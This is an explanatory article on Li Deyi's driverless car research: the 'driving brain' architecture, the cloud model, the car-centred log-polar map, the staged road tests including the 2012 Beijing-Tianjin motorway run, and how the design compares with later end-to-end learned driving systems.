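# Li Deyi's driverless vehicle research and the driving brain

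## Li Deyi, his partners and the idea of the car as a wheeled robot

Li Deyi is a Chinese computer scientist and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who led driverless car and bus projects in the 2010s. In a driverless car, a computer takes in data about the road, chooses what to do and works the steering, accelerator and brakes. Li's main contribution to the field is the idea of what he calls the driving brain, which is software and the computer it runs on. It takes over a human driver's remembering, judging and deciding, and it stays the same when engineers change the car's sensors. His group ran driverless cars from Beijing to Tianjin and a driverless bus from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, and Li made many public predictions about how soon such vehicles would become common.

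Li Deyi was at least in his mid-fifties when he began researching vehicles. He finished his doctorate in Britain and decided to return to China in 1983, Zhejiang Online (2016) reported in a long interview with him at the age of 72. Hangzhou Dianzi University's profile *李德毅* (2019) identifies the university as Edinburgh, gives his military rank as major general, and credits him with research on databases and work on large state electronic information systems. Accounts differ on when the vehicle research began. Li and Zheng (2015), in *轮式机器人的实践与展望* ("Wheeled robots in practice and prospect"), wrote of 15 years of work on intelligent vehicles, while Zhejiang Online wrote a year later of ten.

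By 2016 Li was president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and a part-time professor at Tsinghua University and the National Defence University. Hangzhou Dianzi University also lists him as director of the information science department at the National Natural Science Foundation of China. Zhejiang Online's 2016 list omits that post, and profiles like the university's often keep old titles, so it is unclear when he held it. The foundation paid for much of the research and has run the Future Challenge, a contest for driverless cars, since 2009. Li no longer heads the association, whose chairman in July 2025 was Dai Qionghai (China Daily, 2025).

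### How a driverless car works

Engineers usually describe automated driving as a chain of tasks. Zhu and Liu (2023), in *人工智能在自动驾驶研发中的应用* ("Artificial intelligence in autonomous driving research and development"), divide it into sensing the surroundings, locating the car, deciding and planning, and controlling the vehicle. If a car is coming up behind a slow lorry, for example, its sensors detect a large object 60 metres ahead, and its positioning system places the car in the right-hand lane, two kilometres before its exit. The decision software then chooses whether to overtake or stay in lane, and the control software sets the steering angle and pedal pressure accordingly. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Automotive Control in Intelligent Era*, treat the whole history of car automation as a process of gradually strengthening, and eventually replacing, the driver at each of these stages.

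Each type of sensor supplies something different:

- Lidar measures distance with laser light and gives a detailed picture of the shapes around the car.
- Radar does the same job with radio waves. The picture is coarser, but it includes speed, and it holds up better in rain and fog.
- Cameras supply colour and markings, so they are what the car relies on for traffic lights, signs and painted lanes.
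- Satellite positioning (GPS, or the Chinese BeiDou system) gives the car's place on the map, as long as the receiver has a view of the sky.

Li's papers often call lidar "laser radar", so "radar" in them can mean either lidar or radar. *Technology of intelligent driving radar perception based on driving brain* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which Li co-wrote, describes using radar to detect fixed and moving obstacles and to track the moving ones. *脑认知的形式化* ("The formalisation of brain cognition"; Li, 2015) also includes sensors for the vehicle's own tilt and heading in its list of equipment.

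Li and Zheng accepted that no sensor is perfect, but they calculated that combining several would make failure rare. If satellite, camera and radar navigation each fail one time in a hundred, a car using all three is lost only when they all fail together, which in theory happens one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). They give the same figure for aircraft, and one in a thousand for an experienced professional driver. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that any one of the three systems could guide the car alone. Neither assumption holds very well on a real road, because fog degrades cameras and lidar at the same time, and a satellite receiver cannot detect a pedestrian. One in a million is therefore better read as a best case than as an estimate.

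People in the industry grade automation by levels, but the scale has changed. *A study on key technologies of unmanned driving* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2016, with Li as last author) is the fullest account of Li's project in English. It uses a scale that the US road safety agency issued in 2013, which stops at level 4. The scale in common use now goes up to 5.

| Level | US scale of 2013 | Scale in common use now |
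|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | No automation |
| 1 | Separate automatic functions | Help with steering or with speed |
| 2 | Automatic functions working together | Help with both, while the driver supervises |
| 3 | Car drives itself within limits | Car drives itself within limits; a human takes over on request |
| 4 | Car drives itself completely | Car drives itself within limits and needs no human there |
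| 5 | (none) | Car drives itself everywhere |

So "level 4" in a paper from 2016 can mean what people now call level 5. In *专家称智能驾驶将跻身国际科技竞争核心领域* ("Experts say intelligent driving will join the core of international technological competition"), Liu (2025) reported a forecast for ordinary cars by Zhang Yongwei, who chairs the industry forum China EV100. Zhang expected level 2 functions to pass 70% penetration in China in 2026, and expected the rules for admitting level 3 cars to loosen.

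### Why Li says "wheeled robot"

Li dislikes the term "driverless car" and prefers "wheeled robot". The first reason he and Zheng give is that a machine becomes a robot when it is no longer only your tool but can communicate with you and be your partner. They compare this partnership to that of a rider and a horse. The rider must always be able to step in, so Li wanted dual control, in which either the human or the machine can drive. A good horse will also carry an injured rider home, and Li and Zheng hoped that a wheeled robot would one day take a driver who falls ill on the road straight to hospital.

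The second reason matters more to the engineering. Karl Benz built his first car in 1885, and Li and Zheng argue that 130 years of development have made the car's mechanics very good. Steering and speed already have separate controls that a person can operate with little effort, and a computer can control the car at the same two points. Researchers therefore need to replace the driver rather than invent a new vehicle. This reasoning leads to the driving brain, and it explains why Li's group focused on software that models a driver's mind and left the engine and chassis mostly unchanged.

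Li gave a third reason when Zhejiang Online asked him why driverless cars interested him so much. He said he would rather call them wheeled robots because they have uses away from the road. Later in the interview, he talked about vehicles on fixed routes in ports and satellite-guided tractors that plough in the far north-east and in Xinjiang.

The idea of the car as a partner looks more like an aspiration than a specification. The interaction that Li and Zheng describe in their test vehicles is modest. The car announces road information and its own condition by voice, and passengers can start it, stop it or change its speed from a tablet. These functions are useful, but a lift with voice announcements has many of them. Zhang and colleagues, writing a few months later, predict that cars will become "personal mobile sharing tools", and Li and Zheng themselves quote much the same phrase approvingly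 from an American magazine. That prediction is hard to reconcile with a definition under which mere tools are not robots. It was the claim about mature mechanics that shaped the research.

It also put Li on one side of a choice that Chinese engineers still face. Zhang and colleagues distinguish an "intelligent route", in which each car perceives and decides for itself, from a "network route", in which the car is an adjustable node in a managed traffic system. They expected the two to merge. Li and Zheng agreed that better-equipped roads would help but wanted research to concentrate on the car, which fits their view that the missing part is a driver. A decade later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) again describe two main paths in *Current Status and Development Trends of Autonomous Driving*. They associate the one centred on the individual vehicle with Europe and America, and call the other,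 which links vehicle, road and cloud computing, distinctively Chinese.

### The cloud model

A driver's knowledge is full of words with no number in them. Keep a safe distance. Ease off a little. Li had worked on how a computer might handle such words before he built cars, and his answer was the cloud model, a method for turning a vague word into numbers and back again. (The name has nothing to do with cloud computing.) It describes a word with three numbers. Take "a safe distance" to the car in front at some fixed motorway speed, with figures invented for illustration:

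- **Expectation** (*Ex*) is the most typical value, say 50 metres.
- **Entropy** (*En*) is how far the word stretches around that value, say 8 metres.
- **Hyper-entropy** (*He*) is how unsettled the stretch itself is, say 1 metre. Some drivers use the phrase strictly and others loosely.

The usual version is the normal cloud, which *An Intelligent Trust Cloud Management Method for Secure Clustering* (2022) sets out as a pair of draws from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The computer first draws a width, *En′*, and then uses it to draw a distance, *x*:

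$$En' \sim N(En,\ He^2), \qquad x \sim N(Ex,\ En'^2)$$

It then works out how well that distance fits the word, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\mu(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-Ex)^2}{2\,En'^2}\right)$$

Each pair of *x* and *μ* is a "cloud drop", and a few thousand of them plotted together make the cloud. If the first draw gives a width of 9 metres and the second a distance of 59 metres, the fit is about 0.61. If another pair of draws gives a width of 7 metres and the same distance, the fit is only 0.44. The same gap can get different scores, just as two drivers might judge it differently. If the hyper-entropy is zero, each distance has only one fit, and the cloud shrinks to a single bell-shaped curve of the sort that fuzzy logic (an older mathematics of vague categories) already used. *Multicriteria Group Decision-Making Under Uncertainty Using Interval Data and Cloud Models* (2020) describes the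 normal cloud as a combination of probability theory and fuzzy logic.

The score in this example measures how well a distance fits the phrase as drivers use it for the gap they mean to keep, not how safe the distance is. A gap of 90 metres is safer than one of 50, yet it scores close to zero because the curve falls on both sides of its peak.

The method also works in reverse, from data to word. If researchers ask many drivers for a safe distance, the average of the answers gives *Ex*, and the average absolute deviation from it, multiplied by √(π/2), gives *En*. The total variance of the drops is *En*² + *He*², so subtracting *En*² leaves the square of the hyper-entropy, *He*. In the example, the variance is 64 + 1. The hyper-entropy, which distinguishes Li's model from older ones, therefore accounts for only 1/65 of the variance, and a survey of fifty drivers could not separate it from sampling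 noise. This seems to me the method's weakness in practice, at least when the hyper-entropy is small.

Li's essay on brain cognition presents the cloud model as a bridge between data and meaning, but does not say exactly how the driving brain uses it. His colleagues' papers are more specific. *Research of Intelligent Vehicle Variable Granularity Evaluation Based on Cloud Model* (Gao, Zhang and Zhang, 2016) uses the model to grade intelligent vehicles, where the difficulty is turning measurements into verdicts such as "good" or "poor". *Cloud Model Approach for Lateral Control of Intelligent Vehicle Systems* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which Li co-wrote, applies it to steering at various speeds. In a test on a real vehicle, the steering stayed stable within 7 degrees to either side. A 2017 paper extended the approach to longitudinal (speed) control on MengShi, a test vehicle that Tsinghua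 and the Army Military Transportation University developed under Li.

Those uses were in controlling the wheels and scoring the results. Zhang and colleagues explain the driving brain itself, including its map of the car's surroundings and its decision module, without using the cloud model. The World Robot Conference's *LI Deyi*, an undated speaker profile, says that the driving brain imitates the uncertainty of human driving, but that is weak evidence for what the software contained. The cloud model has also been used outside driving, as in *Multi-dimensional evaluation on a rural integrated energy system* (2025), which credits Li with the model and uses it to rate a rural power and heating scheme.

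### The partners

Li ran the work through a loose group of universities, military institutes and one bus company. The 2016 paper shows part of this group. It lists Zhang Xinyu and Guo Mu at Tsinghua University, Gao Hongbo at a software laboratory at Beihang University, and Li Guopeng and Liu Yuchao at the Institute of Electronic System Engineering in Beijing. Li Deyi is listed under all three. Beihang and the institute demonstrably supplied researchers, notably Gao, who is first author of the papers on radar, evaluation and steering. Tsinghua also supplied researchers and helped develop MengShi.

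The Army Military Transportation University, which also appears in English versions of the papers as the Academy of Military Transportation or the "Institute of military traffic", supplied vehicles. Zhang and colleagues credit it with Lion No. 3, which drove from Beijing to Tianjin in 2012. Most of the money came from the state. In the same paper, they acknowledge six grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, one from the national high-technology programme known as 863, and a consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

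Yutong, a bus maker in Zhengzhou, was the commercial partner. Yutong (2016) says that Li worked with the company to develop driverless technology, and its bus made the run to Kaifeng in August 2015. In 2016, Li told Zhejiang Online that a driverless bus he had made with Yutong was already carrying employees around the company's new-energy vehicle plant.

That makes Yutong something of an exception. Zhang and colleagues complain that Chinese carmakers "lack passion and commitment" for driverless technology. They write that cooperation ends once the manufacturer has provided a vehicle and helped fit the parts that let a computer steer and brake. Li and Zheng had already seen the problem with this division of labour, though it might seem natural for a project whose premise is that the car is finished and only the driver is missing. They wrote in 2015 that no customer would buy an expensive test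 car that a laboratory had modified after it left the factory, and that institutes and universities could no longer rely on converted cars and closed roads. They also thought that manufacturers' own intelligent cars were already on the road and that development was moving into mass production, a much more optimistic view of the industry than the complaint Li put his name to a few months later.

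## How the driving brain works

In the mid-2010s, hardly any two driverless test cars had the same sensors. VisLab, a laboratory at the University of Parma, relied on cameras, fitting ten to its car Braive, while Google's team relied mainly on lidar. *Technology and Application of Intelligent Driving Based on Visual Perception* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2017), which Li co-wrote, surveys several such layouts and finds no agreed plan for choosing or placing sensors. There was also no standard for how much detail maps should hold. Li and Gao (2018), in *A Hardware Platform Framework for an Intelligent Vehicle*, trace the resulting trouble to a direct connection from the software that processed a car's sensor data to the software that made its decisions. A team that changed the sensors or moved to another vehicle therefore had to rework the decision software as well.

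Li and Gao's remedy is a fixed data format between the sensors and the decision software. Each sensor's software translates what the sensor detects into this format, and the decision software reads nothing else. The entry for a lorry ahead looks the same whether a camera or a lidar detected it. Li calls this the formalisation of driving cognition, because the format has to hold everything a driver's mind works with at the wheel. A new sensor still needs new translation software, but the decision software doesn't have to be rewritten. Li and Gao write that the decision software can then move to another vehicle with little or no change.

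They say this holds only if the driving information stays complete. That is a large condition, because a car that loses its only camera can no longer tell a red light from a green one, and no data format can supply the missing information.

### One cycle, from sensor to wheel

Li and Gao divide driving into a perceptive space, where signals come in, a cognitive space, where the driver or the computer makes sense of them, and a physical space, where the car moves. Take again the car coming up behind a slow lorry:

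1. In the perceptive space, the sensors write raw signals into buffers, where new data constantly overwrite old. The human counterpart is sensory memory, which takes in a great deal and keeps it for an instant.
2. In the cognitive space, processing modules pull out whatever bears on driving, such as lane lines, lights, signs, pedestrians, other vehicles and the car's own position. They discard the rest. The lorry survives this step and the advertisement on its side does not. This stands in for a driver's selective attention.
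3. A mapping module uses the car's position and heading to fetch the relevant material from long-term memory. That consists of the driving map, with its lane widths, signs and fixed obstacles, and the driving operation models, which are standard procedures for tracking a path, following a vehicle, changing lane and overtaking.
4. The fresh findings and the stored knowledge meet in a shared data pool, the counterpart of working memory. The lorry and the free lane beside it are now part of one description.
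5. The decision module reads the pool, takes account of traffic rules and the planned route, chooses a behaviour (overtaking, say) and plans a path and a speed. Li and Gao call the output a "cognitive arrow cluster", because engineers can display it as arrows.
6. In the physical space, the control module turns the path and speed into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Zhang and colleagues, in the 2016 paper, compare this part to the cerebellum. The car moves, the sensors pick up a changed scene, and the cycle starts again.

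The shared pool also sends information back to the sensor modules to narrow the area they need to search. Google's engineers narrowed the search for traffic lights in this way by marking the lights' positions and heights on a map in advance. The software could then calculate where in the camera image each light should appear and search only there. According to the 2017 paper, this method has an accuracy of 0.99 and a range of 150 metres.

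Much of the brain vocabulary gives new names to ordinary software components. A buffer that new data overwrite, for example, is standard in any program that handles sensor signals. The analogy does contribute one design rule, that decisions draw on working memory and never directly on sensor input, and this makes the software portable.

Li also included a driver's temperament in the driving brain. Some people keep a longer distance from the car in front than others, and the operation models represent such differences as parameters (a following gap of two seconds instead of one and a half, for instance). The driving brain has no counterpart to emotion. Li and Gao leave out anxiety and fear, which can make people drive dangerously, to keep the car's behaviour safe and stable. The English text of the 2016 paper is garbled on this point and reads as nearly the opposite.

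Researchers at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore later developed a machine learning model that imitates the amygdala, a part of the brain that processes emotions. *'Fearful' self-driving cars are safer on the road* (NTU, 2024) describes how they built expected harm and uncertainty into the model so that the car would learn defensive driving. This conflicts less with Li and Gao's view than it seems to, because they wanted to keep out panic, and "fear" in this model is a calculation that makes the car more cautious. Li's scheme could include something similar among its style parameters.

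### The driving situation map

The fixed format is a map with the car always at its centre. Zhang and colleagues call it the "cognitive map of driving states", while Li usually calls it the driving situation map. In an essay on brain cognition, Li stresses that it uses the driver's own coordinates instead of a static map's, so it records a lorry by its direction and distance from the car.

Concentric rings and straight spokes divide the area around the car into cells. The rings are not evenly spaced. Their radii grow exponentially, so that each is a fixed percentage larger than the one inside it:

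$$r_n = r_0\,(1+g)^n$$

Here *r*₀ is the radius of the innermost ring, *g* is the growth from one ring to the next, and *n* is the number of steps outward. The logarithm of the radius rises by the same amount at every step, so the researchers call the coordinates log-polar. The angle runs from 0 to 360 degrees, starting from straight ahead.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first ring has a radius of 1 metre and each later ring's radius is 10% larger than the one before. After 49 steps the radius is about 107 metres. With a spoke at every degree, the map has 49 × 360 = 17,640 cells, while a square grid 200 metres on a side with 10-centimetre cells would have 4 million. Having fewer cells matters when a single industrial computer with a laptop-class processor has to do everything, as it did in the test vehicle MengShi.

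The saving comes from recording distant areas in less detail. In this example, a cell five metres ahead is about half a metre deep and 9 centimetres wide. At the outer edge, a cell is almost 10 metres deep and 1.7 metres wide, which makes it longer than a car. A driver at 100 km/h covers 10 metres in just over a third of a second, so the lack of precision at that distance is tolerable for planning a lane change but less so for judging a gap.

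Zhang and colleagues then trim the map to 20 metres at the sides, because a car cannot slide sideways and only about five lanes matter on a marked road. (They think the full circle suits drones better.) If that means 20 metres on each side, the cut removes a little under a quarter of the log-polar map's cells in the example, because most of them lie close to the car. The same cut would remove four-fifths of the square grid's cells, leaving 800,000. The log-polar map is still smaller by a factor of about 60, down from 227.

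The cells store information relevant to driving: road markings, moving obstacles, fixed obstacles such as kerbs and speed bumps, and traffic lights and signs. Because all of this is hard for an engineer to view at once, the researchers split the map into "driving CT figures", named after the slices of a medical CT scan. Each figure shows one or a few kinds of information.

Their example figure shows only the road markings within 10 metres of the car. Each type has its own grey value: 250 for a stop line, 200 for a pedestrian crossing, 150 for a solid yellow line, 100 for a solid white line and 50 for a broken white line. The figure shows five parallel solid white lines, a stop line about 6 metres ahead and a crossing close to it. The lines have jagged edges, and the stripes of the crossing have merged into a single block.

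Zhang and colleagues consider this harmless, because the block is still clearly a crossing and the decision is the same. They are surely right about the crossing, since the car has to stop at the line whether there are eight stripes behind it or nine. They also say that the angles in real use are finer than in the figure, which fits the arithmetic. With a spoke at every degree, a cell 7 metres away is only 12 centimetres wide, which is narrow enough to keep painted stripes apart.

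They extend the argument to distant detail in general, where it is weaker. A cell nearly two metres wide may contain both a cyclist and the edge of a parked van, and the difference between them matters. The cells covering that spot shrink as the car approaches, so the detail returns, but whether it returns early enough depends on the car's speed.

The figures are mainly a debugging aid. According to the paper, traffic lights and signs do not need their own figure because their effect on a decision depends little on which cell they occupy. The car cannot drive by one figure alone, since the decision module needs the whole map.

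### What people wrote in and what the software learned

The driving brain is modelled on a driver's mind, but most of the software described in the papers of 2016 to 2018 did not learn from drivers. People wrote the traffic rules and defined the format. The papers treat the driving map and the operation models as prior knowledge, and describe no procedure for learning either from recordings of human driving.

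Learning from data comes earlier, in recognising objects. The 2017 paper describes software that extracts features from a camera image by fixed methods and passes them to a support vector machine, which learns to classify objects from labelled examples. In 2018 Gao, Li and others published a method that classifies objects from combined camera and lidar data, using a convolutional neural network that learns its own features. Both methods can help identify a lorry ahead, but neither is used to decide whether to overtake it.

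When the 2017 paper imitates a human habit, it uses a rule. Drivers focus most on the stretch of road that could soon endanger them, so the researchers limited one of their algorithms to the nearest 10 metres. They based this distance on a top speed of 20 km/h on rough ground and a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. Braking constantly at that rate, the vehicle would stop in 2.6 metres. The paper allows at least 5 metres, then increases this to 10 to cover computing time and the gradual build-up of braking force.

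The camera software estimates how far the road extends to the left and right, which sets the width of a rectangle 10 metres long. If the lidar detects obstacles inside it, the software cuts the rectangle off at the nearest one, so an obstacle 7 metres ahead leaves 7 metres of drivable road. This is sensible for a slow vehicle, but a person chose the 10-metre length, and it would be far too short at 80 km/h, where the same braking takes 41 metres.

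Li and Zheng wrote in 2015 that memory matters more than computation. Their evidence was that the same person drives very differently on familiar and unfamiliar roads. The driver's ability to reason is the same on both, so they attributed the difference to experience, which they equated with memory. In an essay the same year, Li divided thinking into memory, computation and interaction, and suggested that the computation may come down to a single algorithm, the comparison of similar things. On that view, a driver handles a junction largely by recalling similar ones.

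Li's essay treats forgetting as a mark of human intelligence, because people condense what they see and keep the gist rather than simply storing it. The driving map is an odd match for this theory, because it is supposed to record lane widths and signs precisely.

The same difficulty affects Li's best-known illustration. He told Zhejiang Online in 2016 that a taxi driver who knows Beijing by heart would need at least two years to learn Tianjin equally well, but that a car with the driving brain could be ready for Tianjin in perhaps two days if he swapped its driving memory. He said the same could be done for Chongqing, Chicago and New York. His broader point was that every person has to learn a skill afresh, while one machine's skill can be copied to all the others at no cost.

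Copying is a real advantage, but the example describes loading a map, and somebody has to survey Tianjin first. In two years, a taxi driver also learns things that the papers do not list among the contents of a driving map, such as how local drivers merge and which of them will give way. The two-day figure seems to be an offhand estimate of the time needed to install existing data.

Li later gave learning a larger role. In the position paper *Future vehicles*, Li, Ma and Gao (2020) propose "learnable wheeled robots" that inherit knowledge and also learn for themselves. They write that most self-driving technology can already learn from "benchmark drivers", people whose driving is good enough to copy, but they focus on emergencies where copying fails. When a car begins to roll over, human drivers often panic and do the wrong thing, so recordings of them are a bad guide. Li, Ma and Gao therefore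 propose "negative learning", which uses analysis of rollover accidents and the pooled judgement of accident experts to work out what a car should do instead. They hope to extend this method to other emergencies, such as punctures.

This is a good reason not to imitate people everywhere, and it is consistent with the earlier decision to leave emotion out. It also shifts much of the teaching back to experts. The 2020 design would then combine learning from drivers with instruction by experts, while the earlier driving brain would have relied mostly on instruction.

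It is hard to say how closely any of this resembles human driving. Li and Gao write that driving brain cognition can approximate the overall awareness of the human brain, but neither their paper nor the 2016 one compares the software's choices with those of people in the same situations. The field also has no agreed standard for measuring the resemblance. In *Human-Like Decision-Making of Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Traffic Scenarios*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues find no unified theory of human-like decisions and large differences between existing methods. In *Automated Vehicles, the Driving Brain, and Artificial Intelligence*, L. Zheng (2022) lists the cognitive mechanism, testing and validation among the unaddressed issues of brain-inspired driving.

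### A fixed format against learned driving

The main objection to the driving brain is that a fixed format discards information before anyone knows whether it matters. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb might glance over her shoulder. If the format has entries for her position and speed but none for where she is looking, the decision software cannot use the glance, however clearly the camera recorded it. A system that learns to steer directly from images can use it, if its training data contain enough people who glanced and then stepped out.

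Li's side has two replies. The first is that the format is portable, whereas a network trained on one arrangement of cameras may need retraining for another. The second is that engineers can inspect the format. If the car brakes for no visible reason, they can check the CT figure for obstacles. A phantom obstacle suggests a fault in the perception software, and an empty road suggests one in the decision module. Engineers can't make this check on a single network that goes from image to steering. However, the CT figure shows only what reached the map, so it would omit the pedestrian's glance without any sign that something was missing.

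Zheng Nanning's group at Xi'an Jiaotong University also started from the human brain but arrived at a different design. In *Brain-inspired cognitive model with attention for self-driving cars*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) criticise the usual sequence of perception, planning, decision and control as inefficient and poor at adapting and learning. Their alternative, from 2017, has three parts. A convolutional neural network plays the role of the visual cortex. A "cognitive map" describes how the objects in a scene relate to one another. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, uses that map to direct attention and to remember what the car has been doing.

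The group trained and evaluated the model on more than 40,000 labelled images from three cameras, recorded together with the human driver's actions at each moment. Li's earlier papers lack this kind of direct learning from drivers. For lane changes, the researchers compared the model with an older method six times in simulation, with obstacles appearing at random times and a top speed of 40 km/h. They tested vehicle following 100 times on a 2,000-metre single-lane road, with varying noise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model drives much as people do and makes driving significantly safer, but two tasks at modest speeds are weak evidence for the safety claim.

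Their model also differs less from Li's than the criticism suggests. It keeps an explicit map between seeing and acting, and it accepts navigation instructions from outside, which the group considers an advantage over networks that turn an image directly into a steering angle. The group and Li disagree mostly about whether engineers should design the steps in between or the model should learn them from training data.

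The field has since come to rely more on training data. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Driving Agents*, describe a profound shift from modular designs, such as the driving brain, to end-to-end ones, in which training shapes everything from sensor input to driving. One landmark is UniAD, which won the best paper award in 2023 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Hongyang Li, a UniAD researcher not to be confused with Li Deyi, also proposed BEVFormer, which the University of Hong Kong describes as a bird's-eye-view perception model. Like Li Deyi's car-centred map, BEVFormer lays out the surroundings as a grid seen from above, but training determines what its cells contain, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a fixed list of road markings and obstacles.

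The earliest attempts to use large language models for driving gave the model a written description of the scene and asked it how to drive. Liu and colleagues object that such models understand images weakly and depend too much on the description. This repeats an earlier objection to the driving situation map. Vision-language models take in the images directly, but the survey classes them as observers and commentators, not drivers. Vision-language-action models also produce the driving itself. Their training sets are much larger than those Zheng's group had. CoVLA, one of those the survey lists, contains 10,000 video clips and 6 million frames.

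Some of this work has returned to memory, which Li put first. The survey includes DiLu, a language-model system that retrieves past experience and reflects on it as it drives. DiLu is arguably closer than Li's own driving map to his account of a driver recalling similar situations.

Companies have followed the researchers. Momenta, a Chinese supplier of driving software, says that its end-to-end model outperforms rule-based algorithms and draws on data from mass-produced cars. It also advertises a world model, a system that predicts how a scene will develop. Liu and colleagues are more cautious. They judge that world models have yet to pass strict automotive validation, and that vision-language-action models are still some way from large-scale, highly reliable commercial use. They also list explainability, which was a strength of the CT figures, among the unsolved problems.

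There is still a case for studying human drivers. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported on a Tsinghua experiment that tracked drivers' eyes and compared their attention with that of driving algorithms. The researchers concluded that the algorithms' main weakness was in picking out what matters in a scene by its meaning. Li's group had dealt with that problem by listing what counts as relevant, and the finding suggests that a longer list would not be enough.

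Several researchers have tried to keep an explicit structure and add learning to it. *Towards the Unified Principles for Level 5 Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a framework of "brain, cerebellum and organs" that combines self-learning with prior knowledge. *NL2CA* (2025) reviews a separate tradition, going back to 2006, in which psychologists' models of the mind are used as virtual drivers. The early versions could not learn, so they often worked in only one kind of situation. A 2024 version that learns by trial and error reportedly outperformed a standard learning algorithm and remained easy to interpret.

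## The road tests and what they showed

Li's group did much of its road testing in MengShi, whose equipment Li and Gao list in their 2018 paper. The car has four lidars. A lidar sweeps one or more laser beams across its surroundings, and each beam traces a line of points, so an eight-line lidar measures at eight heights and a single-line lidar at one. MengShi has an eight-line lidar on the roof, a four-line and a single-line one at the front for low obstacles, and another single-line one at the back beside a millimetre-wave radar. Three cameras behind the windscreen detect signs and traffic lights. A positioning unit combines satellite signals with measurements of the car's movement, so it can still estimate the car's position for a while when the satellite signal drops out.

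One industrial computer processes all of this and sends commands to the steering, brakes and throttle. The engineers added a separate electric steering system and a second, electrically controlled brake system in line with the original one. A person can still drive the car normally, as dual control requires.

The roof lidar is modest compared with the 64-line model from the American company Velodyne that many Chinese teams used. Li and Gao accept that the Velodyne model could meet the requirements of the decision software, but they point to its cost. Li was proud of managing without it. He told Zhejiang Online that the press was amazed in 2012 when his team's car drove itself from Beijing to Tianjin, but said the remarkable thing was that it had no American 64-line lidar on its roof.

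### The test ladder

Li and Zheng wrote that cars at contests and test sites misbehaved in strange ways that kept coming back, and that teams tried one thing after another without finding the cause. If a car brakes for no reason, the fault may lie in a camera, a lidar, the positioning, the brakes or some combination of them. Their remedy was to test in a fixed order and add parts gradually:

1. After the engineers convert the vehicle, a third party checks its handling. The controls must respond correctly to the driving brain's commands, and a person must be able to drive the car as well as before.
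2. On closed ground, the team tunes the control module, then the radar module (which includes lidar), then the camera module.
3. On open roads in light traffic, the team tests pairs: radar with satellite positioning, camera with satellite positioning, and radar with camera.
4. On typical open roads, everything runs together.

This is a sensible way to find faults. If the camera and the radar each work alone but fail as a pair, the problem is probably in how the software combines them. The pair tests could also have checked whether the sensors fail independently, as Li and Zheng's one-in-a-million figure assumes, simply by counting how often both sensors in a pair failed at once. Li and Zheng report no such counts. They also set no pass mark for moving up a step, such as a number of kilometres without human help, so the ladder can't be used to judge when a car is safe enough.

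### From Beijing to Tianjin

On 24 November 2012, a black sport utility vehicle drove itself 114 km along the motorway from the Taihu toll station in Beijing to the Dongli toll station in Tianjin in 85 minutes. Zhang and colleagues report that it averaged 79.06 km/h, reached a maximum of 105 km/h, overtook 12 times and changed lanes 36 times, with no manual intervention. Xu Youchun, the professor in charge of the programme at the Military Transportation University, said the "driver" only entered the destination and pressed the start button (quoted in Wang, 2012, *Driverless vehicles travel road to future*).

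The vehicle was tested in real traffic. The team had planned to have a car get in its way so that it would need to overtake, but weekend drivers did this anyway, according to a Chinese news report that eChinacities translated. The steering wheel did not respond to touch until someone pressed a button, which let a human take over at once.

The translated report gives 33 passes instead of 12, but the car changed lane only 36 times. Pulling out to overtake and moving back takes two lane changes, so 12 separate passes of that kind would need 24 and 33 would need 66. The report lists passing a vehicle in a neighbouring lane separately from "active passing", so the higher figure may include slower cars that the vehicle passed without changing lane. The report also counts 11,812 changes of direction, which is more than two a second, so most of them must have been tiny steering corrections.

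The Kurzweil Library's *Chinese-made unmanned vehicle passes freeway test* (2013) reports that outside bodies, including the National Natural Science Foundation and the Beijing Institute of Technology, certified that nobody had intervened. The foundation had an interest in the result because it funded Li's group. The institute's certification is more credible, because the institute entered its own cars against the university's in the Future Challenge and beat them a year later.

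Zhang and colleagues call the Beijing to Tianjin runs the first successful driverless trips on a motorway between Chinese cities. But they also describe a 286 km drive from Changsha to Wuhan in 2011 by a car from the National University of Defense Technology, with 2.24 km of manual intervention. Their claim therefore holds only if trips with human help are excluded.

One clean run is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the software had needed rescuing twice an hour on average, at random moments. Its chance of getting through 85 minutes (1.42 hours) untouched would still have been

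$$e^{-2 \times 1.42} \approx 0.06$$

or about one in 17. Li told Zhejiang Online that the team did the drive 18 times in 2012, and in 18 attempts even software that bad would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one clean run. The outside witnesses make it less likely that the team simply publicised its best day, since they presumably had to agree on a date beforehand. Li also said that the team wrote 18 reports, recording every stop, turn of the wheel and use of the brakes. The number of interventions in each of the 18 would be worth more than any figure from the run in November.

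Measuring an accident rate would take far more driving. Li and Zheng estimate that an experienced professional driver has roughly one accident in 1,000 hours, which is a high rate and therefore an easy one to beat. Even so, a team would need about 3,000 accident-free hours to show with 95% confidence that its car did better. At the average speed of the Tianjin run, that is about 237,000 km.

Zhang and colleagues claim that 20 experiments between Beijing and Tianjin covered a total of 20,000 km, but 20 trips of 114 km make 2,280 km, or 4,560 km if the car also drove itself back each time. The 20,000 km most likely covers all the group's testing, which fits Wang's report of more than 10,000 km of tests by December 2012. The number of runs is easier to explain, because 18 in 2012 and two more by early 2016 would make 20.

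Another run took place in worse weather. *Longitudinal Control for Mengshi Autonomous Vehicle via Gauss Cloud Model* (2017) describes a test of the cloud-model speed controller between the same two toll stations, a distance it gives as 121 km, at 32°C and with moderate rain in Tianjin. The researchers set the controller's parameters from a month of driving in Beijing, four hours a day, recorded once a second. Little else in the system came directly from recordings of human drivers. The researchers found the controller's speed and acceleration stable, but this does not show how well the car chose when to overtake.

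### Was it MengShi, and did it have a driving brain?

Zhang and colleagues call the 2012 car Lion No. 3, Li and Gao call it MengShi, and AFP calls it "Fierce Lion 3" in *China unmanned car to 'help driver sleep'* (2013). These are versions of the same name, which Wang gives in Chinese as "Junjiaomengshi 3". *Mengshi* means "fierce lion", and *junjiao* is short for military transportation.

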